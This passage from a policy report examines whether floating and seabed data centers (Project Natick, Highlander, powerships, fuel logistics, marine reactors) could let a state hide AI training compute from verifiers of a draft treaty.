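Schedules may also slip. Mitsui and Kinetics planned to start converting their ship in 2026. But that November, TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) still described Mitsui as wanting to build a new ship or convert an existing one.

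In 2009, Google received a patent on a "water-based data center" that would hold containers of servers on a ship or platform, cool them with seawater and draw power from waves. Four years later, reporters noticed two Google barges stacked with containers, one in San Francisco Bay and one in Portland, Maine, and many took them for floating data centers. Google said it was considering using a barge as a space where visitors could learn about new technology, and it later dropped the project. The barges were easy to see from shore, but observers guessed wrong about what was inside.

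### How many hulls a large cluster needs

The Mitsui–Kinetics ship's published dimensions are 120 by 21.2 meters, an area of 2,544 square meters. Its planned capacity of 20 to 73 MW is therefore 8 to 29 kW per square meter, compared with 5.5 kW for the Stockton barge and about 1.3 kW for Vertiv's containerized designs on land, counting the whole site. A ship can fit more computing into the same area because it can have several decks, needs no outdoor coolers and can use generators on another vessel.

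The upper figure of 73 MW looks achievable. The ship's gross tonnage of 9,731, a measure of enclosed volume, corresponds to about 33,500 cubic meters. Under the assumptions used earlier for containerized sites, 73 MW would require about 160 containers for computing, switching and power distribution. They would fill 15,700 cubic meters, or just under half of the ship's enclosed volume. The rest would have to hold the pumps, heat exchangers, tanks and passageways.

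Reaching 150 MW would take eight such ships at 20 MW each, or three at 73 MW, since two would fall 4 MW short. The ships would also need a grid connection or at least one powership, so a fleet that generated its own electricity would have at least four large vessels.

Newer chips would reduce that number. NVIDIA advertises 0.6 kW per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 60 MW and fit in one ship at the upper figure.

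Larger ships are also available. Mitsui and Hitachi point out that a car carrier has about 54,000 square meters of floor, comparable to Japan's largest data centers on land. At Stockton's density of 6.5 MW in 1,858 square meters, a car carrier would hold about 190 MW. A conversion takes about a year and can reuse the ship's own generators and water intakes, according to @IT's *「データセンターの土地がない」なら浮けばいい、サーバはついに“移動式”の時代* (2026). But those generators would supply only a small part of the 190 MW, so electricity would limit a car carrier long before floor space did.

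### Hiding in port and at sea

A commercial data center in port leaves a long paper trail. Nautilus needed approvals from five federal and state agencies in addition to its lease from the California State Lands Commission. The lease requires it to report its energy use every year and monitor the river's temperature around the outlet. The commission's staff may also survey the hull with underwater robots. The California State Lands Commission's *Staff Report 35* (2023) shows that a lender also has an interest in the site, because Nautilus pledged the lease, which now runs to 2038, as security for a loan of up to $43.8 million.

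The Stockton barge is not mobile in practice. The 2018 report says that Nautilus could send it to other berths in an emergency, but EBDG's *Data Barge*, the naval architects' account, calls it "permanently moored". Another berth would need piles, a 10 MW connection and fiber before the barge could resume operating there. The same constraint keeps containers in place on land, although towing one barge is simpler than loading dozens of trucks.

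A barge that stays put could still be hard to identify. The 2018 report describes a plain off-white exterior with no logos. The barge has no cooling towers or chillers, which make a small hall on land look suspicious, and its 6.5 MW is below the smallest size at which Clymer's classifier is known to work. An analyst would have to notice the substation and backup generators on shore and connect them with the barge. A vessel with its own power plant might not need either, but it would have exhausts and fuel deliveries.

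Inspectors can know where a floating data center is without knowing who uses it or for what. Data Center Dynamics reports that an undisclosed AI company contracted for 2.5 MW on the Stockton barge. If that company filled its space with H100s, a training run there could reach the draft treaty's ban threshold in about 12 days. Inspectors could check a declared barge like any other data center, but a satellite image of it would not show such a run.

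Building data centers in shipyards also changes where a verifier has to look. Samsung says it could deliver a data center in as little as 12 months, partly because workers would fit out the server halls in South Korea while others prepared the berth in the United States. Repeated images of the berth would show a few months of dock work and then the arrival of a finished data center. The longer and more revealing part of construction would take place at the yard. Few yards can build hulls this large, so those yards are easier to watch, but they are also full of other large steel structures under construction.

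Companies moor their data centers beside cities for the customers, fast connections and cheap electricity, so their preference for ports is weaker evidence about what a cheating state might do. A state training a secret model has no customers and might accept expensive fuel and slow links in return for a vessel that inspectors can't easily find. Karpowership has more than 10,000 MW of generating capacity installed across 19 countries, so floating power on this scale is routine. The planned Kraaken and Atomarine's barges would combine computing on a similar scale with their own power offshore, but nobody is known to have built such a site. An undeclared one would probably be the first of its type, and its builders would have to solve in secret the problems of access, communications and power that led the NYK group to begin at the quay.

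The units that already roam are much smaller. KNKX's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026) reports that Panthalassa's buoys would float hundreds of miles from shore and that the company has opened a factory to build them on an assembly line. Its Ocean 3 buoy generates only about 30 kW, enough for about 30 H100-equivalents. That exceeds the 16 that the draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities, but one such buoy would need more than two and a half years to reach the ban threshold. Ocean 4, at 200 kW, would need nearly five months. Five Ocean 4 buoys could reach the threshold in a month if they could work as one cluster over their satellite links.

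Blue Core would be a greater concern if Mocean reached its targets of 500 kW to 1 MW per float, because a single float could then pass the draft treaty's threshold in one to two months. Mocean's chief executive says the floats would sit so low in the water that they would be "basically invisible" from land, though they may still be visible to satellites. The company is still far from its targets. Its trial unit, which spent 13 months at sea, produced about 10 kW, a fiftieth of the lower target, and less when the waves were small.

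## Sealed data centers on the seabed

A data center capsule on the seabed is out of sight once the work boats have left, whereas a barge or ship stays visible even if its contents are hidden. Microsoft ran two such capsules as experiments between 2015 and 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander now runs them commercially. A cable to shore normally carries power and data, so the computers work as a remote part of a network on land.

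### Two ways to handle the pressure

Water pressure rises by about one atmosphere for every 10 meters of depth. At 36 meters, where Microsoft put its larger capsule, the load on each square meter of hull is about 37 tonnes. Engineers can build a hull strong enough to resist that load, or they can fill a lighter hull with something that pushes back equally hard.

Microsoft chose the strong hull. Its larger capsule was a steel cylinder filled with dry nitrogen at one atmosphere, the normal pressure at sea level. Nitrogen keeps out the oxygen and moisture that corrode electronics. Fans move heat from the servers to radiators on the back of each rack, and seawater flows through the radiators and out again. According to Microsoft, the French shipbuilder Naval Group adapted this system from submarine cooling.

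Subsea Cloud, an American company, proposes a pod with the same pressure inside as outside, so that the walls can in principle be thinner. The pod would contain a dielectric fluid, a liquid that barely compresses and doesn't conduct electricity. Gas would not work because the sea would squeeze it to less than a quarter of its volume at 36 meters. The servers would sit in the liquid, which would carry heat from the chips through the walls to the sea.

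Liquid probably suits AI hardware better than gas. Microsoft's larger capsule averaged 20 kW per rack, while the DC45 container on land allows 150 kW for each liquid-cooled rack. Reviewers told Teague and colleagues they doubted anyone would use gas-filled capsules for frontier training. A nitrogen capsule could presumably hold liquid-cooled racks too, with pipes in place of fans, but no company is known to have run racks that dense under water in either design.

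### Project Natick, from factory to seabed and back

The idea came from a 2013 internal Microsoft paper co-written by Sean James, who had served on US Navy submarines. Microsoft began Project Natick the next year, hoping to put computing close to coastal cities, save on cooling and replace slow construction with factory-built units.

The first capsule, about 3 meters long and 2 meters across, weighed 17 tonnes and held a single rack with the computing power of 300 desktop PCs. In August 2015 the team lowered it to a depth of about 11 meters, roughly a kilometer off the coast of California, where it ran for 105 days. The team operated it from their offices near Seattle, and a diver checked it once a month. Microsoft reported that nearby shrimp made more noise than the capsule, though a single rack is a poor guide to how loud a large cluster would be. Cooling took about 3% of the total power,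 compared with 25 to 40% historically in air-cooled buildings on land.

The second capsule was meant as a full-size building block. According to Microsoft, it held 864 servers in 12 racks and drew 240 kW. It was 12.2 meters long and 2.8 meters in diameter, about the size of a shipping container, so that ordinary trucks and ships could carry it. Naval Group loaded and tested the computers in Brest, bolted the capsule shut and sent it to the Orkney Islands in Scotland by truck and ferry. There, workers fastened it to a triangular base filled with ballast.

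On June 1, 2018, a crew towed the capsule out to sea, half submerged between the pontoons of a barge. A remotely operated vehicle fetched the end of a power and fiber cable from the seabed. The crew attached the cable at the surface and switched the data center on before lowering it, so they could still fix a bad connection. Ten winches and a crane then lowered it a foot at a time onto a slab of rock 36 meters below. From then on, a station on shore controlled it.

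The crew raised the capsule in July 2020. Microsoft says that lowering and raising it each took a full day and needed unusually calm seas, at a site where storm waves can exceed 18 meters. When the recovery plan changed, the team found that the company network link to the site would shut down at the end of May and that nobody could extend it. According to Microsoft, engineers had to rework the connection from its London facility to keep the servers online.

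After the capsule was raised, workers washed off a thin coat of algae and barnacles, and researchers took gas samples through a valve. A truck took the capsule to a yard in the north of Scotland, where Naval Group unbolted the end cap and slid out the racks. In Microsoft's planned commercial version, workers would then load new computers and return the hull to the sea. Each set of computers would run for up to five years without maintenance, and each hull would last at least 20 years.

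Microsoft advertised a deployment time of less than 90 days from factory to operation. That excludes design work, since Microsoft chose Naval Group 19 months before the capsule went into the water. Later copies would be quicker to build.

### What the failure counts show

Microsoft left 855 servers under water for 25 months and eight days and ran another 135 in an ordinary data center on land for comparison. Six of the underwater servers (0.7%) and eight of those on land (5.9%) failed, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. This fits Microsoft's statement that the underwater failure rate was one-eighth of the rate on land. The BBC's *Microsoft's underwater data centre resurfaces after two years* reports eight underwater failures, which would make the rate about one-sixth of the land rate, so six is more likely to be right.

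The number of servers also differs between accounts. Microsoft gives a figure of 864, or 72 per rack, but the comparison covers only 855, and neither Microsoft nor the press reports explain why. The difference matters little, because even if the other nine had all failed, the underwater failure rate would be 1.7%, less than a third of the rate on land.

The submerged servers very probably did fail less often, since chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 5,000 trials. But with only 14 failures in total, the size of the advantage is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio of failure rates runs from about 3 to about 30, and even that range is valid only if failures were independent. Microsoft tested only one capsule of this size, in one place.

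The cause is even less certain. The project team suggested that nitrogen corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and that nobody was there to bump the equipment or pull on cables. DCD reports that Microsoft also pointed to the steady temperature outside. The underwater servers differed from the ones on land in all of these ways at once, so any of these explanations could be right. In 2020 the team still described its explanation as a hypothesis and sent failed servers to headquarters for analysis. If nitrogen and the absence of people account for most of the benefit, an owner could get it from a locked, nitrogen-filled room on land.

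The trial provides little evidence about AI training, because the capsule had no GPUs, the processors that do most of that work. It had Intel server processors and FPGAs, which are chips that engineers can reconfigure for particular tasks. Its workload also tolerated failures better than AI training does. When a server failed, operators took it offline and the others kept running, whereas a failure during a large training run can interrupt thousands of chips. Teague and colleagues add that nitrogen may prevent faults in the chips but would not prevent faults in the optical links between AI servers.

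Microsoft's reliability comparison also didn't cover deliberate interference. In *AquaSonic* (2024), Sheldon and colleagues attacked hard drives with sound from off-the-shelf underwater speakers. Teague and colleagues explain that a hard drive reads and writes data with a tiny head held just above a spinning disk, and that sound at the drive's resonant frequency shakes the head off its track. The effect was strongest near 5 kilohertz, within a sensitive range of 2.0 to 8.9 kilohertz. The sound slowed groups of drives that stored data together and, within minutes, forced computers out of a shared storage system.

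The Orkney capsule held 27.6 petabytes of disk storage, so a design like Microsoft's could be vulnerable to this kind of attack. A training cluster could avoid it by using solid-state drives, which have no moving heads, or by keeping its storage on land, but it would still be exposed to cruder attacks. The explosions that broke the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022 showed that saboteurs can destroy large structures on the seabed and that it is hard to establish who did it. A state that hid a cluster under water would have to consider that a rival who found it might sabotage it.

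### Why Microsoft stopped

In 2024 Noelle Walsh, who ran Microsoft's cloud data centers, confirmed to DCD that Project Natick was over. "My team worked on it, and it worked," she said, but added that she was not building underwater data centers anywhere. Microsoft said it would keep using Natick as a research platform for ideas such as liquid immersion.

Outside engineers have mostly blamed the difficulty of reaching the hardware. Mark Seymour of Cadence Design Systems, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial*, said that submerged servers are harder to update and upgrade, and that technicians already complain about servicing servers in tanks of liquid on land. Teague and colleagues point out that new GPUs appear every 12 to 18 months, while a sealed pod is supposed to stay down for three to five years.

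A cloud company that can't upgrade its machines loses customers. Old chips are less of a handicap for a state breaking a treaty, since it might need the capsule for only one training run of a few weeks or months. Repairing machines during that run would be a more serious problem.

### Highlander's sites in Hainan and Shanghai

Teague and colleagues report that Highlander is the only company currently running underwater data centers commercially, but they take most of their figures from company statements and press reports. Highlander's older site lies off Hainan, an island in southern China. The company tested equipment there in 2021, installed a first commercial module in 2023 and added a second in February 2025. Each capsule is about 18 meters long and 3.6 meters across, holds about 400 servers and sits about 35 meters deep. DCD reports that the 2023 installation weighs 1,433 tons, so unlike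 Microsoft's, it was too heavy for a truck to deliver in one piece.

Highlander's long-term target is 100 modules. ITPro reports that 100 units are already under water off Sanya, a city on Hainan, but that appears to be a mistake. Even the full target would be modest by AI standards, at 2 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 2,000 H100-equivalents if the company counts 16-bit operations. Highlander has not disclosed which processors it uses or how much power the site draws.

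The newer site, off Shanghai, gets more than 95% of its electricity from an offshore wind farm through a submarine cable and the rest from the grid. Teague and colleagues report that the first phase was operating at 2.3 MW in May 2026 and that 24 MW is the planned capacity after full construction, though some press accounts describe the site as a 24 MW facility in full operation. The first phase has 192 racks averaging about 12 kW each, less than in Microsoft's capsule and far below what dense AI systems use.

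The Shanghai structure is also not fully submerged, so Teague and colleagues leave it out of most of their analysis. It shows that a company can power and cool a couple of megawatts of computers in the sea. But because it breaks the surface, it is visible from above, and a state trying to hide its computing would gain little from copying it.

### Two companies without a verified site

Subsea Cloud announced a demonstration pod called Jules Verne for the coast of Washington State and a trial off Norway whose first phase was due in 2024. Jules Verne is a 6-meter container with 16 racks and about 800 servers, designed for a depth of 9 meters. It would draw about 1 MW, although the company advertises a range of 0.5 to 1.8 MW. Subsea Cloud claims that it can reach and raise a pod in 4 to 16 hours, which would make repairs much easier. Nobody has demonstrated this at scale, and Teague and colleagues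 found no independent evidence that the company has any underwater data center in operation.

NetworkOcean, an American startup, planned to sink a 0.5 MW test capsule a few meters below the surface of San Francisco Bay for one hour. Two California agencies objected that it lacked permits, and the capsule was still not in the water when Teague and colleagues wrote. NetworkOcean says it has reserved 2,048 H100s, which would need 2 to 3 MW, or four to six times the test capsule's capacity.

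### Scaling up to 100,000 H100-equivalents

Teague and colleagues estimate the size of a frontier-scale site by assuming that it needs 150 to 200 MW and that each pod supplies 2 MW, which gives 75 to 100 pods. They place the pods 15 to 30 meters apart, center to center, so that crews can install them and heat can disperse. Each pod takes up 225 to 900 square meters of seabed. The smallest layout, 75 pods at the closest spacing, covers 1.7 hectares. The largest, 100 pods at the widest spacing, covers 9 hectares, or about a dozen football pitches.

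The closest spacing, 15 meters, looks optimistic. The base under Microsoft's capsule measured 14.3 by 12.7 meters, so neighboring bases of that size would be as little as 70 centimeters apart. A crew on a barge would have to lower each base into place with that little clearance, perhaps in a strong current.

The assumption of 2 MW per pod is also untested. It is more than eight times the power of Microsoft's capsule, and Teague and colleagues acknowledge that it exceeds any independently verified underwater deployment. They chose it because they considered it more realistic for a site that a state might build in a few years. The hull probably has enough space, because HPE already supplies 1.5 MW in a 12-meter module on land and Highlander's Hainan capsules are longer. At 1 MW per pod, the cluster would need 150 to 200 pods and up to 18 hectares.

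The table extends their method to smaller clusters and to pods with the same power as Microsoft's. It uses 1.5 kW per H100, except in the last two rows. The 200 MW row is Teague and colleagues' upper estimate, which allows for denser hardware. The final row uses NVIDIA's advertised 0.6 kW per H100-equivalent.

| Cluster | Power | Pods of 240 kW | Pods of 1 MW | Pods of 2 MW | Seabed area with 2 MW pods |
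|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1.5 MW | 7 | 2 | 1 | Under 0.1 ha |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 63 | 15 | 8 | 0.2–0.7 ha |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 625 | 150 | 75 | 1.7–6.8 ha |
| 100,000, upper estimate | 200 MW | 834 | 200 | 100 | 2.3–9 ha |
| 100,000, 2026 chips | 60 MW | 250 | 60 | 30 | 0.7–2.7 ha |

A 150 MW cluster would have 625 times the power of the Orkney capsule and 65 times what Highlander's Shanghai site had in May 2026. When Microsoft first discussed expanding, it talked about linking a dozen or more Orkney-size capsules, for a total of about 3 MW.

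Installation would also be slow. If each pod needed a full day of calm weather, as Microsoft's did, one barge would need 75 to 100 such days to install the cluster and the same number to raise it. Using more barges would be faster but easier to notice. Teague and colleagues expect a site this large to be most exposed during construction and maintenance.

These obstacles shrink quickly as the cluster gets smaller. At 1.5 kW per chip, a single 2 MW pod could hold about 1,300 H100s. If the chips kept working, they would reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about three weeks. The owner would need one hull, one cable and a day or two of good weather. A capsule with the same power as Microsoft's could run about 160 H100s and reach the threshold in six months. With 2026 chips, it could run the equivalent of about 400 H100s and reach the threshold in ten weeks. Microsoft's capsule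 stayed underwater for more than two years, although nobody has shown that a cluster of AI chips would last as long without repair.

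## Supplying power without a visible grid connection

Every seabed data center so far has received its electricity through a cable. A cable allows the computers to be out of sight, but its land end normally needs a substation sized for the whole cluster. An owner who wants to leave no trace on the grid has to generate power at the site from delivered fuel, waves, wind or a reactor. Fuel is a weaker constraint than it looks, because one large ship's cargo of liquefied natural gas (LNG) holds enough energy for a training run of several times 10^26 FLOP.

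### Cables from shore

Submarine power cables are a mature technology. Teague and colleagues point out that those carrying direct current routinely handle gigawatts, several times the 150 to 200 MW that a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need. Alternating current is simpler over short distances because ordinary transformers can step the voltage down at the far end. A long alternating-current cable wastes part of its capacity charging and discharging itself on every cycle, so engineers use direct current instead and put a converter station at each end. A cluster far from the coast would need room for a converter station in a hull or on the seabed.

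A floating data center that draws power from shore through a subsea cable doesn't need generators, fuel tanks or exhaust. Samsung's 50 MW floating design can either use a subsea cable or generate its own power with LNG fuel cells, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Heavy Industries recruits Greek shipowner and Supermicro*. But few ships can lay a heavy power cable, and a verifier can look for the same kind of grid connection at its shore end as at a data center on land.

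### Turbines on trailers

On land, the largest example of off-grid power is the plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that supplies Colossus 2. The grid couldn't deliver enough electricity in time, so SpaceXAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that by July 2026 the site had 69 of them and a capacity of about 1,775 MW. A common model produces 16.5 MW, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, so seven would cover a 100 MW load and one would cover 10 MW. Mobile generators are attractive mainly for their speed. SpaceXAI switched on its first Memphis cluster four months after the first ones arrived.

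The turbines can be away from the computers they power. The gas burns in Mississippi, and power lines carry the electricity across the state line to the data center in Tennessee. The data center has no utility supply and only a small domestic gas line, so an analyst who looked for generators next to the building would find too few to power it.

The turbines are easy to see and hear. Black fabric covers the fence and trees screen part of the site, but the exhaust stacks rise above both. The site has a $7 million sound wall, yet the reporter for Scientific American compares the noise to a plane that takes off and never leaves. Outsiders have also tracked the number of turbines better than they could have from the company's statements. The company acknowledged 27 turbines in January, state regulators counted 46 in May, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Journalists also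 established which ones were running. Thermal drone images in Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* showed 15 of the 27 trailer-mounted units in operation.

All of these observers knew where to look, and the site was enormous. A single turbine on an industrial estate would be much harder to notice, though it would still have a stack and produce steady, loud noise and hot exhaust.

The site would also need fuel. Portable turbines waste heat that a combined-cycle plant uses to make more electricity, and Scientific American reports that combined-cycle plants can be about 1.5 times as efficient. If a combined-cycle plant reaches 55% efficiency, a portable turbine reaches about 37%, and 100 MW of portable turbines burn some 470 tonnes of gas a day. A road tanker holds roughly 18 tonnes of LNG, so the site would need about 26 deliveries a day, more than one an hour, which would be conspicuous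 at any building other than a fuel depot.

A 10 MW site would need two or three fuel tankers a day, but a 1 MW site would need only one every four days, which few people would notice. A thousand H100s could reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP on about eight tanker loads of fuel.

A gas pipeline removes the need for fuel trucks and is mostly invisible once buried. But someone has to build the connection and meter the gas, which creates a record much like a utility's. SpaceXAI avoided starting from scratch by buying a former power plant site beside an existing gas plant. Verifiers could look for industrial customers whose gas use doesn't match what they produce. This check would work against a private company, but a cheating state probably controls its own gas supplier and can falsify the records.

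### How much fuel a ship must carry

Suppose a ship uses 100 MW of electricity in total and its engines turn 48% of the fuel's energy into electricity, a good but realistic figure for large gas engines. The fuel must then supply 100 ÷ 0.48 = 208 MW of heat. LNG is mostly methane, which releases about 50 megajoules per kilogram, so the engines burn 4.2 kg a second, or 360 tonnes a day.

A standard modern LNG carrier holds 174,000 cubic meters, the reference size in LNG Industry's *Wood Mackenzie forecasts requirement for over 650 new LNG carriers by 2040*. LNG weighs 450 kg per cubic meter, according to Baltic Exchange's *Reference Values for Marine Fuels*, so a full cargo weighs about 78,300 tonnes. At 360 tonnes a day, it lasts 217 days, or just over seven months.

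Efficiency is the least certain input. At 40% instead of 48%, the cargo lasts six months. The energy content of LNG matters less. The teaching slides *Alternative fuels in detail* give 53.6 megajoules per kilogram, which would add only about two weeks, and that figure probably includes heat that leaves an engine in water vapor.

Heavy fuel oil, the thick residue that many large ships burn, holds 42 megajoules per kilogram, according to the same slides. An engine needs more of it than LNG by weight (430 tonnes a day for 100 MW), but the oil is more than twice as dense, so it takes up about half the space. The table compares the two fuels at the volume of a full-size gas carrier and in an 18,600 cubic meter tank, the size used for LNG fuel on some of the largest container ships.

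| Load and fuel | Fuel per day | Volume per day | 18,600 m³ lasts | 174,000 m³ lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW, LNG | 360 t | 800 m³ | 23 days | 7 months |
| 100 MW, heavy fuel oil | 430 t | 433 m³ | 43 days | 13 months |
| 10 MW, LNG | 36 t | 80 m³ | 7.6 months | 6 years (less with evaporation) |
| 10 MW, heavy fuel oil | 43 t | 43 m³ | 14 months | 11 years |

The six-year figure is unrealistic because LNG slowly boils in its tank. *Energy Transition*, a brochure from the Turkish powership company Karpowership, gives a boil-off rate of 0.15 to 0.18% a day for its LNG carriers. In a 174,000 cubic meter ship, that is 117 to 141 tonnes a day. A 100 MW load would burn more than this, so no gas would be wasted. A 10 MW load would use only 36 tonnes a day, and the cargo would be gone in 18 to 22 months unless the ship could turn the vapor back into liquid. Newer tanks lose less gas to boiling.

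These endurance figures can mislead because a training run ends after a set number of operations. A small cluster takes longer than a large one but burns about the same amount of fuel. At 1 kW per H100-equivalent and 40% of rated speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 690 megawatt-hours. Cooling and other overheads would add perhaps 10 to 20% to the table's figures, and chips that draw 0.6 kW would cut them by two-fifths.

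| Size of training run | LNG | Heavy fuel oil | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 104 t | 124 t | Six road tankers of LNG |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,040 t | 1,240 t | Three-fifths of the fuel on the smallest powership |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10,400 t | 12,400 t | A third of the fuel on the largest current powership |
| 10^27 FLOP | 104,000 t | 124,000 t | 1.3 full cargoes of LNG |

For all but the very largest runs, a secret ship could leave port with all the fuel it needed, so a verifier could not count on catching it when it refueled. Refueling matters more if the owner wants to keep a cluster busy for years, or if the ship is small.

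### What the fuel leaves for servers

An LNG carrier's tanks fill most of its hull, so the computers would normally go on a second vessel. Atomarine plans this arrangement, and it presents an LNG carrier as the type of ship its first gas-fired power vessels would be based on.

Putting the equipment and its fuel in one modest hull forces a trade-off between computing power and time between refuelings. In the ship that Mitsui and Kinetics plan to convert, 73 MW of equipment would leave about 17,800 cubic meters free, by the estimate given earlier. If fuel filled half of that space, LNG would last 15 days and heavy fuel oil 28. At 20 MW, the computers would need far less room, and filling half the free space with fuel would give three months on LNG or five and a half months on heavy fuel oil.

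A very large ship has room for both the fuel and the data center. According to The Maritime Executive's *Fuel Comparisons Must Consider Energy Density*, that 18,600 cubic meter LNG tank takes up about 500 of a container ship's 22,000 slots, each the size of a 6-meter container. At that ratio, seven months of LNG for 100 MW would take some 4,700 slots. The 378 boxes estimated earlier for 100,000 H100-equivalents, including generators, would take about 760. Together they would use about a quarter of the ship. Nobody has built such a vessel, and a shipyard would have to install the tanks and generators.

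Most ships' own engines would not supply enough electricity. The main engine of a large cargo ship can produce tens of megawatts, but it usually turns the propeller through a shaft, and the separate generators for pumps, lights and refrigerated cargo are much smaller. Cruise ships and many gas carriers drive their propellers with electric motors, so they already have generators that could supply tens of megawatts to computers while the ship is stationary.

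### Powerships

Powerships solve this problem by using the whole vessel to generate power. In May 2026, Karpowership (2026) reported a fleet of 45 powerships with over 8,500 MW of capacity, in service in 14 countries. The 10,000 MW figure in the 2025 announcement with Mitsui may be higher because it included earlier projects or plants on land.

In the next table, the output and fuel capacity of each class come from the company's brochure. The endurance figures assume heavy fuel oil and 48% efficiency.

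| Class | Output | Length | Fuel on board | At full output | At 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | 415–470 MW | 285–300 m | 38,000 t | 19–21 days | 89 days |
| Orca | 200–260 MW | 135–140 m | 8,500–10,700 t | 8–12 days | 20–25 days |
| Shark | 110–240 MW | 160–240 m | 830–5,500 t | 1–12 days | 2–13 days |
| Mermaid | 70–80 MW | 90–110 m | 2,800 t | 8–9 days | – |
| Seal | 34–40 MW | 80–85 m | 2,045 t | 12–14 days | – |

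At full output, most of these ships carry only enough fuel for a week or two, because they normally sit in ports with regular deliveries. The fuel would last much longer if the ship ran well below capacity. A Khan supplying 100 MW could power a 10^26 FLOP run for the full 29 days it would take and have two-thirds of its fuel left. A Seal could supply 10 MW for nearly seven weeks.

Karpowership (2026) has begun building four 300 MW power ships, each only 136 meters long, for delivery in 2028. According to SlashGear's *These Floating Power Plants That Can Fuel Hundreds Of Thousands Of Homes*, it also plans a 600 MW class, with the first ship due to arrive at a Singapore shipyard for conversion in December 2027.

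Karpowership says that a powership can start supplying a grid within 30 days where the connection already exists. Connecting a powership to a data ship could be simpler, since both would be afloat, and Data Center Frontier's *Kinetics and Mitsui O.S.K. Lines Launch Innovative Floating Data Center Platform* reports that the two companies' data center could operate while under way. However, using a powership would not be enough to hide a data center. Karpowership describes itself as the owner of the world's only powership fleet, so if one of its vessels went missing or moored beside an unexplained ship, a verifier would have only one company to ask. A state could build its own powership, but it would need a shipyard and a large order of engines.

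### Refueling at sea

For longer operations, LNG is the harder fuel to obtain discreetly. The world had 804 active LNG vessels at the end of 2025, according to PortNews' *IGU says LNG vessel fleet grew 8.4% to 804 units in 2025* (2026). Sixty were floating terminals or storage units, leaving fewer than 750 that could deliver a cargo. They load at a few dozen export terminals, and a new carrier takes two and a half to three years to build. However, a 100 MW site would need a full-size carrier only every seven months, and the carrier could stay alongside as the fuel tank.

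The engines burn natural gas, which arrives as a liquid and must be warmed back into gas before it reaches them. Karpowership usually does this on a separate terminal ship. Its 2026 project in Mexico pairs a 250 MW powership with one, and MarineLink's *Seatrium Takes Ninth FSRU Conversion from Karpowership* describes a terminal ship under conversion that will be able to supply 600 million cubic feet of gas a day. A 100 MW load needs about 17 million cubic feet a day, so one terminal ship could serve many such sites. A data center supplied this way would be a group of three large vessels, which is a much rarer sight than a single ship.

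Heavy fuel oil is easier to get, because thousands of tankers carry it and small bunker vessels deliver it in most ports. A 100 MW ship with tanks the size of an Orca's would need a delivery about every three weeks.

In a ship-to-ship fuel transfer, two vessels lie side by side for hours, connected by hoses, usually in calm water. Their tracks meet if both broadcast their positions, and radar satellites may show the two hulls together even if they don't. The supply ship also leaves port with more fuel than it can later account for, and an inspector with access to cargo records could compare the amount loaded with the amount accounted for. Investigators would still have to pick the supply ship out of ordinary traffic.

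Even a ship with a year of fuel would need visits to deliver food and spare parts and to relieve its crew. A Khan-class ship has berths for 80 people, and a Seal-class ship has berths for 20.

### Waves and wind

Wave power needs no refueling, but today's buoys produce only tens of kilowatts each. Offshore wind farms are large enough to supply 100 MW, but their output depends on the weather, and even Highlander's wind-powered site off Shanghai keeps a grid connection.

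An isolated 100 MW site would need roughly 200 MW of offshore wind turbines to average 100 MW, plus batteries or engines for calm weeks. The turbines would stand well over 100 meters above the sea and stay in one place, so a private wind farm would draw attention to whatever it supplied. A cable from an existing wind farm would be less obvious, but a verifier could look for diverted electricity by comparing the farm's deliveries to the grid with the output expected from each day's wind.

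### Marine reactors

A nuclear reactor would eliminate both the fuel deliveries and the engine exhaust. According to *Offshore nuclear barges could power ports and data centers* (Blum, 2026), the world's only floating nuclear power station is Russia's Akademik Lomonosov. Its two reactors generate about 70 MW of electricity for an Arctic port. Excluding the power needed for cooling, that would be enough for about 70,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in six weeks.

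Warships have more powerful reactors. The Maritime Executive's *UK Consortium Proposes Floating Nuclear Plant for U.S. Military* (2026) gives 550 MW for each of the two reactors on an American Nimitz-class aircraft carrier and an estimated 150 MW for a Rolls-Royce submarine reactor design. These figures almost certainly measure heat. Steam turbines convert at best about a third of that heat into useful power, which is about 350 MW for the carrier's two reactors together and 50 MW for the submarine. Most of that power normally drives the propellers. To use all of it for computers, a navy would have to install more generators and give up the use of the warship.

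Only the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and India operate nuclear-powered submarines. Most governments therefore could not use a naval reactor to power a hidden data center, but the two powers meant to lead the draft treaty could. Military secrecy already surrounds these reactors, and inspectors would have great difficulty getting aboard. But rival navies have watched one another's nuclear ships for decades and would probably notice if a carrier or submarine stopped operating as one.

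Few civilian ships have used nuclear power. Russia has eight nuclear icebreakers, according to The Progressive's *A New Threat to the Seas* (2026). The American cargo ship NS Savannah ran on nuclear power from 1962 to 1972 but never competed commercially.

Rising demand from data centers has revived interest in floating nuclear plants, though most projects are still proposals. Samsung received an approval in principle in December 2025 for a floating platform with two small reactors, according to *Samsung's U.S. Partnership Targets A Floating Advanced Reactor* (Tomorrow's World Today). A group led by the British company Core Power has proposed a 300 MW floating plant to the Pentagon. In November 2026, the Danish developer Saltfoss sent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission a letter of intent for a reactor barge. *600 MW floating nuclear power barge targets US* (Tripathi, 2026) describes the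 letter as a first step toward early talks about a license.

*Trump Administration Eyes Offshore Nuclear to Power AI Boom* (Slav, 2026) reports that two US agencies agreed in July 2026 to coordinate on offshore reactors, but the official in charge said that nobody had planned or approved a commercial one on the US continental shelf. For the next few years, only a state with its own naval or icebreaker reactors could realistically use offshore nuclear power. A commercial reactor barge would also be harder to hide because it would have a license, nuclear inspectors and a known berth.

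### Smoothing the load

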